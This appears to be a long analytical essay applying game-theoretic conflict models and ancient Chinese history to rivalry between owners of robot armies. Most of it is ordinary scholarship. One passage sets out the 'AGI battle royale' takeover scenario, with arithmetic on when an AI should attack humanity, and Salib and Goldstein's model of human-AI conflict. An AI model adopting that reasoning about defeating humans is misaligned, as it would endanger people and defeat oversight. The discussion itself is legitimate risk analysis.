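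### The minimum income for survival

Hirshleifer argues that for anarchy to last, decisiveness must be low and contestants' incomes must also exceed the minimum they need to survive. Even perfectly matched rivals could be unable to continue if fighting leaves them too little to live on.

The number of rivals matters a lot. With N equal owners, the same calculation implies that each devotes a share m(N−1)/(N−m) of its resources to fighting. If total resources are 100, each owner's income is 100(1−m)/(N−m).

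| Number of owners | Fighting share at m = 0.5 | Income each at m = 0.5 | Fighting share at m = 0.9 | Income each at m = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 33.3 | 82% | 9.1 |
| 3 | 40% | 20.0 | 86% | 4.8 |
| 5 | 44% | 11.1 | 88% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 47% | 5.3 | 89% | 1.1 |

Suppose an owner needs an income of 8 to stay in the contest. At most six owners can stay in at m = 0.5, and only two at m = 0.9. At m = 0.95, two owners would get 4.8 each, so at least one would have to drop out or submit. Rivalry could therefore end with a single ruler, who would have all 100 and nobody to fight, even where m is below 1 and Hirshleifer's first condition holds.

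This calculation assumes that newcomers bring no resources of their own. Hausken's *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* compares two families of models. In a production-and-conflict model, an extra participant adds its own output to the total, while in a rent-seeking model it only takes a share of a fixed prize, which is a closer description of land and ore than of robots. An owner who arrived with its own mines and factories would therefore leave more for the others than one who only joined the fight over existing ones.

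### When rivals cooperate without anyone to enforce it

Hirshleifer's contest rule makes disarmament impossible almost by assumption. If neither owner has weapons, the first to build one, however small, wins everything. Real conflicts are rarely like that, and under a rule where a small weapon didn't guarantee total victory, two rivals might reasonably choose not to arm.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (Skaperdas, 1992) shows that agents who divide their resources between production and coercion can avoid conflict, even when they meet only once and no contract, court or concern for reputation restrains them.

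An owner that needs its rival's output loses more by moving resources from production into weapons. Suppose two owners split a total output evenly, and each produces half of it without the other's help. If one of them moves 1 per cent of its resources into weapons, the total falls by 0.5 per cent, so it gains only if the weapons raise its share from 50 per cent to more than 50.25 per cent. Now suppose that one makes chips and the other generates electricity, and neither product is any use without the other. The same move cuts the total by 1 per cent, twice as much as before, so the owner gains only if the weapons raise its share above 50.5 per cent.

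In Carvalho's elite club, small weapons programmes may not be worthwhile as long as members depend on each other's products. If robots made each estate self-sufficient, owners would need neither workers nor each other, and that restraint would weaken. This is an inference from Skaperdas's model, since he doesn't discuss automation.

Skaperdas finds that one agent can dominate the other in this model even when they cooperate, so a lack of fighting between owners wouldn't show that power was balanced. He also finds that, other things being equal, an agent has less power the more its resources add to production, because it gives up more by arming. A commander whose machines could do little except fight might therefore end up with more power than a company head whose machines were much more useful.

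### What robots could change

We cannot derive a value of m for robot armies from these papers. Hirshleifer studied conflict in general, so applying his results to AI means guessing how machines would change the conditions he identified.

There are fairly good reasons to think robots would make fighting more decisive. Under Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat in which every unit can fire at every enemy unit, 1,000 machines that fight 800 equally good ones to the end will have about 600 left. Human armies usually retreat or surrender long before the end, which limits their losses. Machines without fear would keep fighting unless their owner recalled them. If the winner could take command of a defeated rival's machines, one victory might double its strength.

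The effect could easily go the other way. If cheap drones and mines could stop much more expensive attackers, a large advantage in effort might win very little ground. A defeated owner might also wipe its robots' software, leaving the victor with scrap. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) extends an earlier model by the political scientist James Fearon to study how the balance between attack and defence affects states' welfare in peace and in war. That balance is different from decisiveness, because even if defence were generally easier than attack, an owner whose defences were slightly better than everyone else's might still end up with nearly everything.

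A more serious weakness of the model is its assumption that the rivals fight over all their resources in every round. Suppose that out of a total of 100, each of two owners has 25 that no attack can reach, perhaps in deep tunnels or in a distant country, so they fight only over the remaining 50. Even if m is so high that the winner takes all 50, it has 75 to the loser's 25, so its lead can't exceed three to one. Secure resources therefore cap the lead in every row of the earlier table. Whether 25 is enough for the loser to remain a threat depends on the survival minimum.

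That minimum means something different for a robot owner than for an elephant seal. An owner could feed and house a family for almost nothing, but staying in the contest might require chip factories, power stations and the AI systems that direct the machines. Many owners might therefore drop out and still live comfortably. The minimum would fall, and more rivals could stay in the contest, if robots learned to build everything from local materials, but it would rise if each new generation of weapons needed a more expensive factory. Today's dependence on a few chip-makers suggests that the minimum is very high.

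A contest between many owners also might not leave just one. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) models family lines that accumulate power over generations, where power is anything that raises the chance of winning a conflict over resources, from campaign donations to armies. Power takes resources to acquire and declines without upkeep. Closely matched rivals push each other to keep accumulating it, so neither gains a large lead. When the gap is already large, the weaker rival loses the incentive to catch up and the stronger one has less reason to extend the lead.

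In small societies, the first force can keep everyone equal. Past a certain population size, equality always becomes unstable, and only strong dictatorships and sufficiently concentrated oligarchies remain stable. Papazyan's result therefore supports the prediction that power would end up with very few people, but not that one of them must remove the rest, since a small group can last.

The difference from Hirshleifer comes partly from the contest rule. In Papazyan's model the chance of winning depends on the difference between the rivals' power, not the ratio, and even a powerless player wins occasionally. The cost of accumulating power also rises steeply when a player tries to do it quickly. Human armies fit this assumption fairly well, because training officers takes years and crash programmes waste money. Robots that build robots might fit it badly. If an owner could double its force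 in a month by letting the factories run, hurrying would add little cost and a leader would have less reason to slow down. The stable oligarchies might not survive that change, but nobody has worked out that case in the model.

### Why China's warring states ended in one ruler

Models like these leave out diplomacy, bribery and luck, so historical rivalries between armed rulers are a useful comparison. *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui, 2004) compares ancient China from 656 to 221 BCE with Europe from 1495 to 1815. Both consisted of independent states that fought constantly and formed alliances against whoever looked strongest. The state of Qin eventually united China in a single empire, while Europe remained divided.

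For about three centuries, the states of ancient China seemed to balance one another. Chu, Qi, Jin, Wu and Wei each became dominant or tried to, and each fell back because of hostile alliances, overexpansion or internal division. Qin was one of the weaker great powers and mostly defended itself, starting only 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers between 656 and 357 BCE.

In 356 BCE Qin started a series of reforms. It replaced the nobility in government with officials appointed on merit and set up an administration that reached individual households. It gave land to every registered man, taxed almost everything above subsistence and conscripted the whole male population. Soldiers could earn land for victories and faced torture or death for desertion. From 356 to 221 BCE, Qin began 51 of the 95 wars involving great powers and won 47 of the 51.

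The six other powers could have stopped Qin by acting together, at least in the early decades, but they attacked each other in 27 of those 95 wars and responded jointly to only eight of Qin's 51 campaigns. Qin defeated or broke up five of the eight alliances, sometimes by bribing ministers in rival courts to have good generals dismissed. In 312 BCE it offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon his alliance with Qi, then handed over only six after he did.

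By 257 BCE Qin held about half the territory in the system, and its six rivals together could no longer match its strength. Hui warns against treating its victory as certain even then, because an alliance under a single commander drove Qin back ten years later. Qin bribed officials at the commander's court to spread a rumour that he wanted the throne, and his king dismissed him.

Conquest had the same effect on the next war in Hui's account, though she doesn't use Hirshleifer's equations. Qin turned captured land into districts that paid taxes and supplied soldiers, and used it as a base for further attacks. It also killed defeated soldiers in large numbers so that rivals couldn't rebuild. In the model's terms, Qin devoted a larger share of its resources to fighting, used its gains in the next round and pushed its rivals towards the survival minimum. Qin began at a disadvantage, which suggests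 that the owner with the largest robot workforce today wouldn't necessarily prevail.

Europe's rulers had the same ambitions, but their methods weakened them. The kings of France and the Habsburgs hired mercenaries, who mutinied when their pay was late; borrowed heavily, which gave lenders control of future taxes; and sold government offices to people who pocketed much of the revenue. Winning a war therefore did little to strengthen a ruler for the next one, and many wars ended with little changed.

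Napoleon came closest to repeating Qin's success, after the French Revolution had introduced conscription, national taxation and promotion by merit. But he still depended on allies, who provided half of the men and resources when he gathered 600,000 troops to invade Russia in 1812. Several of them later changed sides. Qin had raised 600,000 troops from its own population to invade Chu, although all the warring states together probably had fewer people than France.

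This comparison suggests that the number of machines a robot owner has matters less than who can withhold support from that owner. An owner whose own factories produced obedient soldiers would resemble Qin, with no mercenaries to pay and no allies to keep happy. One who rented data centres, bought chips from abroad and relied on outside engineers would be closer to a Habsburg emperor who borrowed to pay his army. The largest owners currently look more like the Habsburgs, but robotic labour would move them towards Qin's position as it replaced those outside suppliers. Hui does not propose this analogy with robot owners.

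Hui finds several rival explanations weak. Mountains and rivers divided the area that Qin unified, just as they divided Europe. The Chinese states shared a culture, but so did the states of Western Christendom. The political scientist Robert Gilpin credited Qin's victory to military technology that favoured attack. Hui finds it very hard to believe that swords and spears helped conquerors while Europe's artillery helped defenders.

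*Survival of the weakest* presents a model in which institutions evolve through conflict, with three possible results: one extractive power rules everyone, several extractive powers balance each other, or several inclusive societies do. Extractive societies have the advantage in a direct fight, so inclusive ones need some other protection. The paper credits the cannon with making their survival possible. If that's right, a single weapon helped to decide whether rivalry ended in hegemony, and robots could matter as much. But historians still disagree about what the cannon did, which shows how hard it is to predict whether a weapon will favour hegemony or balance.

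Two regions are also a small sample. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) studied eight international systems outside modern Europe, where most of the evidence for balancing comes from. They concluded that balancing is not a universal law of systems with many states, and that attempts to balance often failed to prevent one power from dominating. So it is unsafe to assume that robot owners would restrain each other simply because each wanted to survive. However, eight systems are too few to estimate how likely balancing is to fail, and none of them included weapons that could destroy the victor's capital after the war was won.

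States with their own administrations and populations are also only a rough match for individual owners. Medieval lords may be a closer match. In *Feudal political economy*, Desierto and Koyama (2024) model a realm without stable institutions, where every member of the elite commands wealth and soldiers. Depending on conditions, the realm either unites under one ruler or stays fragmented, and it can unite through agreements as well as violence.

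Even a long period of balance can end quickly. Qin spent 120 years taking territory from its neighbours piece by piece. In 236 BCE the strategist Li Si advised its king to move faster, because the other six states might recover and form another alliance. The king took the advice and conquered all six within fifteen years.

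## Why an owner might attack before being threatened

Owners in Hirshleifer's contest never negotiate, but real rivals can, and they know a war would destroy things they both want. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rivals would fight at all when they could agree on roughly the division a war would produce and avoid the damage.

In his example, two people are dividing $100. Either can start a fight that costs each $20, and each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Both can also gain from a deal when one is much stronger. If one had an 80 per cent chance of winning, fighting would be worth $60 to that person and nothing to the other, so both would prefer, for example, a split of $75 and $25.

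An imbalance of power doesn't by itself give owners a reason to fight. An owner with far more machines than its neighbour can demand a larger share, and the neighbour is better off conceding it than losing a war. The lack of a higher authority isn't enough reason either, since two owners could still keep a bargain that suited both.

Fearon assumes that the rivals can divide the prize. Two people can't both be the single sovereign, but a lottery can divide almost any prize by giving each rival a chance of winning it. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses apparently avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. Powell (2006) agrees in *War as a Commitment Problem* that deals better than war exist even when the prize is indivisible. But it is difficult to make rivals stick to them. Whoever lost a draw for the right to rule would have to hand over a robot army, and might decide to fight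 instead.

An owner might attack before being threatened because of a commitment problem, in which rivals would gain from a deal but one of them would later be able and tempted to break it. Two owners of robots could face this problem if either expected to become much stronger, or if each could gain a lot by striking first.

### When one owner is growing faster

Suppose two owners share a prize worth 1 this year and 1 next year, and a war now would decide who gets it in both years. The rising owner would win with probability p this year and p + d next year. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume war destroys nothing.

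If the declining owner attacks now, it can expect 2(1 − p). If it waits, the most the rising owner can offer it this year is the whole prize, worth 1. Next year the rising owner could expect p + d from fighting and will accept no less, which leaves 1 − p − d. The declining owner therefore attacks when:

2(1 − p) > 1 + (1 − p − d), which simplifies to d > p

If p is 0.3, attacking is worth 1.4. When d is 0.4, waiting is worth at most 1.3, so the declining owner attacks even if its rival offers everything it can give today. When d is 0.2, waiting can be worth up to 1.5, and the two owners can agree on peace.

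In the first case, if war did any damage, both owners would be better off with a promise that left the declining owner 0.4 next year instead of 0.3. But by then the rising owner could get 0.7 by fighting, so it would have no reason to keep the promise. Fearon emphasises that the declining side fights because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

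Whether an owner gains by attacking depends heavily on how much damage war does. In the first case, if war destroyed a tenth of what the owners were fighting over, attacking would be worth 1.26 and waiting up to 1.37, so the owner would no longer gain by attacking.

Over a longer future, though, one year's prize is little compensation for the declining side's loss of power. Powell's model runs indefinitely, and if the rivals care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining side attacks whenever d(1 − k) > k, where d is the sudden shift in power and k is the share of the prize that war destroys. The shift must exceed about 11 percentage points if war destroys 10 per cent of the prize, and about 43 points if it destroys 30 per cent. If war destroys half, no shift is large enough.

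The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Suppose the prize is worth 1 a year for ten years, war destroys 5 per cent of it, and the rising owner's chance of winning a war goes from 0.3 to 0.7. If the whole change comes after the first year, the declining owner can keep at most 4.0 by waiting and expects 6.65 from attacking, so it attacks. If the change comes in equal yearly steps, the declining owner can take nearly everything for the first few years, while it is still strong, and about 7.0 in all. That is more than the 6.65 it expects from attacking, so a peaceful deal is possible.

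Robots that build robots could cause a sudden shift of this kind. Suppose two owners start equal, but one doubles its force every year and the other every two years. Under Hirshleifer's contest rule, the faster owner's chance of winning rises in the first year from 50 to 59 per cent if m is 1, and to 67 per cent if m is 2. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, the 17-point rise is well over the 11-point limit. The 9-point rise is under it, but the faster owner's chance would keep rising the next year.

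A rising owner could protect itself by giving away some of its strength. Fearon notes that European states which gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains, which reduced the incentive to attack them. In the two-year example, a rising owner would be safe if it gave up enough machines to keep next year's chance of winning below 0.6. Robots should be easier to hand over than trained regiments, and copying the software that runs them costs almost nothing. But the recipient would want to be sure that the machines contained no hidden instruction to obey their old owner.

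Some concessions could make war more likely. In Powell's analysis, rivals can give up territory piece by piece without fighting if each piece changes the balance of power only slightly, but a mountain pass may suddenly make whoever holds it much stronger. Sharing the only factory able to make advanced chips could also shift power suddenly, so its owner might go to war to avoid doing so.

Li Si's advice to the king of Qin rested on a similar worry that the king's rivals might recover. Fearon's own example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia might never have attacked, but it could have threatened Austria-Hungary with a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, and it could not credibly promise not to. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but he thinks it made German leaders more willing to take risks in a crisis that had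 other causes. A state that expects to lose its advantage doesn't always attack. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union.

Powell describes another reason to attack that requires no shift in power. Deterring a rival forever may cost more than trying to eliminate it. Suppose two equal owners each spend the same share of their income on weapons, and the winner of a war could stop spending on them. Peace gives each owner half the total income minus its weapons spending, while war gives each an even chance of the whole income minus the damage. War therefore has the higher expected payoff whenever it would destroy a smaller share of income than weapons would consume. For owners who armed as heavily as those in Hirshleifer's model, even a very destructive war could appear less costly than continued deterrence.

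That calculation treats a 50% chance of getting everything and a 50% chance of getting nothing as equal to a guaranteed half. Someone who already lives in luxury would probably not accept a 50% chance of death to save money on weapons, however expensive they were.

### The fear of a surprise attack

An owner might also attack because it thinks its rival is about to. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asks whether a small chance of attack can grow as each side worries about the other's worries. He compares this to an armed householder meeting an armed burglar, where each might shoot only because he expects the other to.

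Suppose that an owner who strikes first wins a prize of 1 with chance q, and that war costs each side c. Peace gives each of them half the prize, and a simultaneous attack gives each one half minus c. With q = 0.9 and c = 0.5, the payoffs to one owner are:

| | Rival waits | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner waits** | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| **Owner attacks** | 0.4 | 0 |

If each is certain that the other will wait, both do, since 0.5 is more than 0.4. Peace is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by departing from it alone. But if the owner thinks its rival will attack with chance r, its expected payoffs are:

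- Waiting: 0.5(1 − r) − 0.4r
- Attacking: 0.4(1 − r)

These are equal when 0.1(1 − r) = 0.4r, which gives r = 0.2. An owner who puts the chance of an attack above 20 per cent does better by striking first.

In general, an owner does better by attacking when r > 1 − (q − ½)/c. Striking first raises the owner's chance of winning by q − ½ whatever the rival was going to do. It adds the losses from a war only when the rival would have kept the peace, because a rival that was going to attack would have started a war anyway. The table shows how sensitive the threshold is to these assumptions.

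| Chance that the first striker wins (q) | Cost of war 0.2 | Cost of war 0.5 | Cost of war 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 80% | 88% |
| 0.75 | Attacks regardless | 50% | 69% |
| 0.9 | Attacks regardless | 20% | 50% |

In two of these cases an owner attacks even if it is certain its rival is peaceful. Fearon compares such rivals to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of later punishment usually deters cheating, but here the victim may not survive to carry it out. If the victim could retaliate, attacking would do the attacker more harm, and the threshold for attacking would be higher.

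Robots could raise or lower q. An attack that disabled the enemy's command system might win a war in minutes, but a force spread over thousands of sites with no central controls would be hard to surprise.

In the book version of *Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1980), each side has a known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, perhaps through irrationality or an accident. If both chances are below a threshold, calculating players ignore them, and fear adds nothing to the risk of attack. If either chance is above the threshold, both sides are certain to attack. Suppose that the threshold is 20 per cent and each owner's robots have a 15 per cent chance of attacking by mistake. Neither owner attacks deliberately, and each knows that the other won't. If one owner's chance of a mistake were 25 per cent, the other would attack deliberately, the first would foresee this, and both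 would attack at once.

A small risk can add up to the threshold over time. In Schelling's version with many turns, an owner's decision depends on the chance of an attack at any point in the rest of the game. A 2 per cent annual risk of an accidental attack comes to about 22 per cent over twelve years, so an owner looking that far ahead would attack immediately. This is too pessimistic for real owners, because in the model they gain nothing from the peaceful years in between and cannot make their systems safer.

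Fear does escalate, however, if owners react to it by becoming more likely to attack instead of calculating whether they should. Suppose each owner's chance of attacking is 5 per cent plus half of its rival's chance. Both chances then settle at 10 per cent. If each adds four fifths of the rival's chance instead, both settle at 25 per cent, which is above the threshold at which even a rival who calculates would attack. Schelling thought of this reaction as nervousness, but owners could build it into machines, for example by programming each force to raise its readiness whenever the other did.

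Schelling concludes that an owner can make itself safer by weakening its own ability to launch a surprise attack. If the first striker's chance of winning fell from 0.9 to 0.7, the threshold in the example would rise from 20 to 60 per cent. He also suggests paying to improve the enemy's warning system, which he likens to a partner buying a padlock for a distrustful colleague so that they can share a vault.

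Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often start wars on their own. European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first in July 1914, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks such advantages mainly reduce the range of deals that both sides would accept. In the surprise-attack example, each owner needs at least 40% of the prize to prefer peace to striking first, so only divisions between 60–40 and 40–60 are stable. An owner who had built two thirds of the robots and wanted two thirds of the land couldn't safely insist on it, because the remaining third would be too little to keep the other owner from attacking.

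Powell links this to the earlier problem of shifting power. An owner who keeps negotiating gives a rival the chance to strike first, so waiting weakens the owner's position. A large enough first-strike advantage can therefore ruin a negotiation even when neither side is growing.

### Hidden factories and hidden software

An owner whose power is rising has usually chosen to increase it. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large, rapid shifts in power between states come from military investment, not general economic growth. If everyone can see the investment, the threat of a preventive war deters the state from making it, and peace prevails. If the investment can stay hidden, a state may try to finish arming before its rivals find out. The rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

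The two-year example shows how an innocent owner could become a target. Suppose the declining owner doesn't know whether its rival is building secretly. The rival's chance of winning will rise from 0.3 to 0.7 if it is building and stay at 0.3 if it isn't. Attacking now is worth 1.4 to the declining owner. If the rival offers it the whole prize this year, waiting is worth 1.3 with a build-up and 1.7 without one, so the declining owner attacks if it thinks a build-up is more than 75 per cent likely. If the rival offers only 0.85 this year, that threshold falls to about 38 per cent. Because the declining owner can't tell whether its rival is building, a rival that isn't runs the same risk of attack as one that is.

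Large data centres and robot factories are at least as visible as barracks, because they need buildings, power lines and shipments of parts. But outsiders can't easily tell what a data centre is computing, or whether a factory's machines are meant for farms or for combat. An army needs months to turn recruits into soldiers, while an owner might turn a million delivery robots into a military force with one software update. A rival could therefore count the machines correctly and still not know how dangerous they were.

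Deterrence would also be harder if the same investment had both military and ordinary uses. A state can give up a missile programme and keep its economy, but an owner whose robots build more robots would have to slow its whole business to reassure its neighbours, and they might not trust a smaller concession.

Even owners that wanted peace would have reasons to hide their capabilities. Fearon gives the example of 1904, when Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan would have accepted a compromise, and might have got one by showing how strong it was. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its strength, and explaining the war plan would have helped Russia counter it. Similarly, an owner that had found a flaw in a rival's robots could hardly prove it without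 showing the rival what to repair.

More information doesn't always prevent war. Powell argues that Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more confident about what Hitler wanted, because it was unwilling to satisfy him. An owner with good surveillance might likewise learn that its neighbour intends to rule alone, and attack first.

On the other hand, uncertainty about a rival's aims can be a reason for restraint. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that doesn't know whether its interests conflict with those of a rising one. The declining state can contain its rival in limited ways without going to war, which makes the rival's cooperation a more believable sign of good intentions. Even if the shift in power is large, preventive war is rational in this model only when the declining state knows that their goals are incompatible. An owner could likewise start by refusing to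 sell chips to a fast-growing neighbour and see how it responded.

### Rival machines and trade

Writers on AI risk have made similar arguments about AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The "AGI battle royale" is a scenario with many AI systems at least as capable as humans, each with a single goal that leaves no room for anyone else's, such as filling the universe with a particular kind of paperclip. They threaten one another as well as people, and each has to decide when to strike.

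In this argument, an AI's overall chance of success is its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of rivals it would then have to beat. Suppose the chance of defeating humanity starts at 1 per cent and doubles every year. If the number of rivals starts at one and grows by half each year, the overall chance rises to about 5.6 per cent after six years, so the AI gains by waiting. If the number of rivals triples each year, the overall chance falls from the start, and the AI does best to attack immediately, with a 1 per cent chance. The weakest systems would therefore be the most reckless, because waiting would reduce their chance of success.

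The argument also includes a numerical example in which two AIs could cooperate until they had defeated humanity. If both wait, each gets 50. If only one attacks, it gets 51 and the other gets 10. If both attack, each gets 20. Both therefore attack, but this result depends on the one-point advantage of attacking a partner who waits. If a surprise attack were worth 49 instead, mutual waiting would be an equilibrium, although either AI would still attack if it thought the other was more than about 9 per cent likely to do so.

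Human owners are less likely than paperclip-makers with different designs to have goals that rule out everyone else's, so two of them could each be content with a continent. The point about timing also applies to people, since an owner who expects to fall further behind each year has the strongest reason to gamble on an attack now.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein formally model conflict between humans and AI systems with different goals. In their model, each side does best by default to disable or destroy the other permanently, even though the conflict badly harms both. They propose to change this by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. The two sides could then make many small, profitable trades over a long period, and would lose that income if they fought. They think that a right not to suffer needless harm would do little on its own to prevent conflict,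 because it creates no such income.

Critics object that humans would soon have nothing to sell, since new AI systems could do any job more cheaply. Salib and Goldstein reply that trade depends on what each side gives up to do a job, not only on who does it best. They imagine an AI that wants above all to find prime numbers. It might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better itself, because it would rather spend its computing power on primes. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade might eventually stop being worthwhile.

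Trade could restrain owners of robots too. If peaceful exchange added 0.3 to each side's payoff in the surprise-attack example, the threshold would rise from 20 to 50 per cent. The legal part of the proposal is harder to apply, because courts can enforce contracts only against people they can punish, and owners are assumed to be beyond punishment. Owners would have to keep their bargains for the sake of future trade, and those with self-sufficient estates would have little reason to.

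### Whether abundance would remove the motive

Perhaps the best reason to expect peace is that owners would be too rich to need one another's property. If robots doubled an owner's wealth every year, the owner could gain as much by waiting a year as by conquering an equal rival, without risking anything. Extra wealth also matters less to people who already have a lot. If an owner values wealth at its square root, a guaranteed 50 is worth about 7.1 and an even chance of 100 or nothing is worth 5, so a war for everything would be a bad bet even if it did no damage.

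Any version of the argument that relies on greed has a serious problem. Some things, such as land and ores, would remain scarce, but it is difficult to see why someone with a thousand robot servants would risk death for another thousand.

The reply, in line with Wood's Oligarch Control Problem, is that the main stake is safety and not wealth. The surprise-attack model supports this if its payoffs are chances of survival instead of shares of a prize. Suppose an owner gets no benefit at all from winning and only wants to stay alive. If both sides wait, it survives. If it strikes first, it survives with chance q, and if its rival strikes first, with chance 1 − q. If both attack, its chances are even. Attacking then gives the better chance of survival when:

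(1 − r)q + r/2 > (1 − r) + r(1 − q), which simplifies to r > 2(1 − q)

With q = 0.9, the threshold is again 20 per cent, and making an owner a million times richer would not make it less likely to attack. With q = 0.99, the threshold falls to 2 per cent.

But the reply still depends on some initial reason for suspicion. If both owners only want to survive, peace is best for both, and Fearon finds it far-fetched that two such rivals would fail to reach an understanding by talking. Robot owners might have more trouble, since a malfunction or stolen command codes could start a war that neither wanted. A single owner who wanted to rule alone would also give the others reason for suspicion, if they couldn't tell which owner it was.

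## Why alliances between owners break or hold

With only two owners, the weaker one has no possible ally. With three or more, the weaker ones can combine against the strongest, so having the most machines can be dangerous. But once they have beaten the strongest, one partner can attack the others, and no court or army will punish the attacker.

In *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006; the version published in 2008 is titled *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies*), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin work out which alliances can survive this problem. In their model, each person has a fixed amount of power. Any group with more than half the total can remove everyone else, with certainty and without losses, and those removed never return. The survivors divide everything in proportion to their power. They can promise not to turn on one another later, but nothing enforces the promise.

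### Owners with power 3, 4 and 5

Suppose three owners, A, B and C, have 3, 4 and 5 units of power. None has more than half of the 12 units, so none can remove another alone, but any two could remove the third. If A and B removed C, B would have more than half of the remaining 7 units and would then remove A. A therefore refuses to join. The weaker partner in any other pair would face the same danger, so all three stay together. This is a self-enforcing coalition, an alliance in which no winning subgroup would gain by turning on the other members.

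If a fourth owner with 10 joins, the total is 22, and the original three have 12 between them, enough to remove the newcomer. They can do it safely because they already know that the three of them will hold together afterwards. The newcomer can't save itself by making a better offer to one or two of them, because it would have more than its partners combined and could remove them next.

If the 5 then grows to 8, it outweighs the 3 and the 4 combined, removes them both and rules alone. If the 3 and the 4 had foreseen this, they would not have helped to remove the 10. If the 5 had instead reached 8 while the 10 was still there, the 3, the 8 and the 10 would have allied against the 4. None of those three outweighs the other two combined, and the 3 is a better partner than the 4 because it takes a smaller share.

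The general rule starts with a single owner, who is stable alone, and works up to larger groups. A larger group is stable unless a smaller group inside it is stable and has more than half of the larger group's power. If several smaller groups meet both conditions, the one with the least total power takes over, because that gives each of its members the largest share.

When owners have nearly equal power, the rule gives a simple pattern:

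| Nearly equal owners at the start | Owners left at the end |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 to 6 | 3 |
| 7 to 14 | 7 |
| 15 to 30 | 15 |

When owners have nearly equal power, three can take over a group of up to six, but they have less than half the power in a group of seven, so the seven hold together. Each stable group size is one more than twice the previous one. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones. Rivalry between robot owners of nearly equal power could therefore end well before one becomes sovereign, provided there were at least three at the start.

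The assumption that a bare majority of power is enough to win affects whether the alliance holds. Suppose defence is easier than attack, so attackers need more than 58 per cent of the total. The 3 and the 4 together have 58.3 per cent, so they can still remove the 5. Afterwards the 4 has only 57.1 per cent of what remains and can't remove the 3. The two can therefore trust each other, and the alliance of three breaks. If attackers needed more than 75 per cent, no pair could win and all three would be safe again. Stronger defences could therefore either break up an oligarchy or protect it, depending on how strong they were.

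In a real war, the winners also lose units. Suppose the alliance loses 5 of its 12 units in beating the owner with 10. If the three allies share the losses in proportion to their size, they remain balanced. If the ally with 5 units holds back and loses only 1 while its partners lose 4 between them, it ends up with 4 units against their combined 3 and can rule alone. Each ally would have good reason to let the others fight, and this might stop the alliance from attacking at all.

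### Which divisions of wealth are stable

An owner's power may change with every victory, as in Hirshleifer's contest. *Pillage and property* (Jordan, 2006) models this by making power depend on wealth. In its "pillage games", any coalition can always rob a less powerful one and loses nothing by doing so.

Jordan looks for a stable set of divisions. From any division outside the set, some coalition is strong enough to impose one inside it and would gain by doing so. No coalition can do the same to move between two divisions inside the set. In the simplest case, a coalition's power is just its total wealth. For three owners the results are:

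| Division of wealth | Stable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The other two have no power to take anything |
| ½, ½, 0 | Yes | Each of the rich owners can hold off the other, and the third has no strength to add |
| ½, ¼, ¼ | Yes | The two smaller owners together match the largest |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | No | Any two can rob the third and take half each |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | No | The largest can take everything |

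The third case depends on foresight. The owner with half could rob one of the smaller owners if the other stayed out of it. But the other would then have a quarter against three quarters, and would be robbed next. Because it foresees this, it helps to defend its neighbour. In every stable division among more than three owners, each owner has either nothing or a share from the series 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on.

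An equal three-way split is unstable in Jordan's model, but three nearly equal owners hold together in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues. Jordan's model lets two owners rob the third and divide the loot so that they are exactly matched and neither can attack the other. In the coalition model power can't be transferred, so one of the two would still be stronger and could attack the other.

Robots fit Jordan's assumption better than human followers do, since a captured machine can work as well for its new owner as for the old one. Three equal robot owners might therefore become two. But the two would need exactly equal shares, because a split of 51 to 49 would let the larger owner take everything. Real owners couldn't count factories, machines and software that precisely. *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009) adds production to the model and finds that the balance of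 power is typically too delicate to support every efficient division. A mine might have to stay with an owner who ran it badly, because handing it over would upset the balance.

The approach does not require power to equal wealth. *Strictly monotonic multidimensional sequences and stable sets in pillage games* (2010) lists the conditions that power must satisfy: adding a member to a coalition or making one of its members richer never weakens it, and making every member richer always strengthens it.

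### The three-person duel

The removal of the 10 resembles an old puzzle about a three-person duel, which the economist Martin Shubik named a truel. Ferguson describes Shubik's version in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, in which the players hit their targets 80, 60 and 40 per cent of the time. Chance decides who shoots next, and the last survivor wins.

Each player aims at the more accurate of the other two, because they would least like to face that opponent at the end. The best shot therefore has two people firing at him and a 56 per cent chance of being eliminated first. He wins 30 per cent of the time, the middle player 33 per cent and the worst shot 37 per cent.

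If the players fire in a fixed order instead, the weakest does best by shooting into the ground until one of the others is out. The weakest then gets the first shot in the final duel and wins about 48 per cent of the time.

Ferguson also lets the players choose their accuracy, one after another, before a truel with a random firing order. The first player chooses 50 per cent, although a perfect weapon is available. The second takes the perfect weapon and wins a third of the time. The last chooses slightly less than 50 per cent and has the best chance of winning, about 42 per cent.

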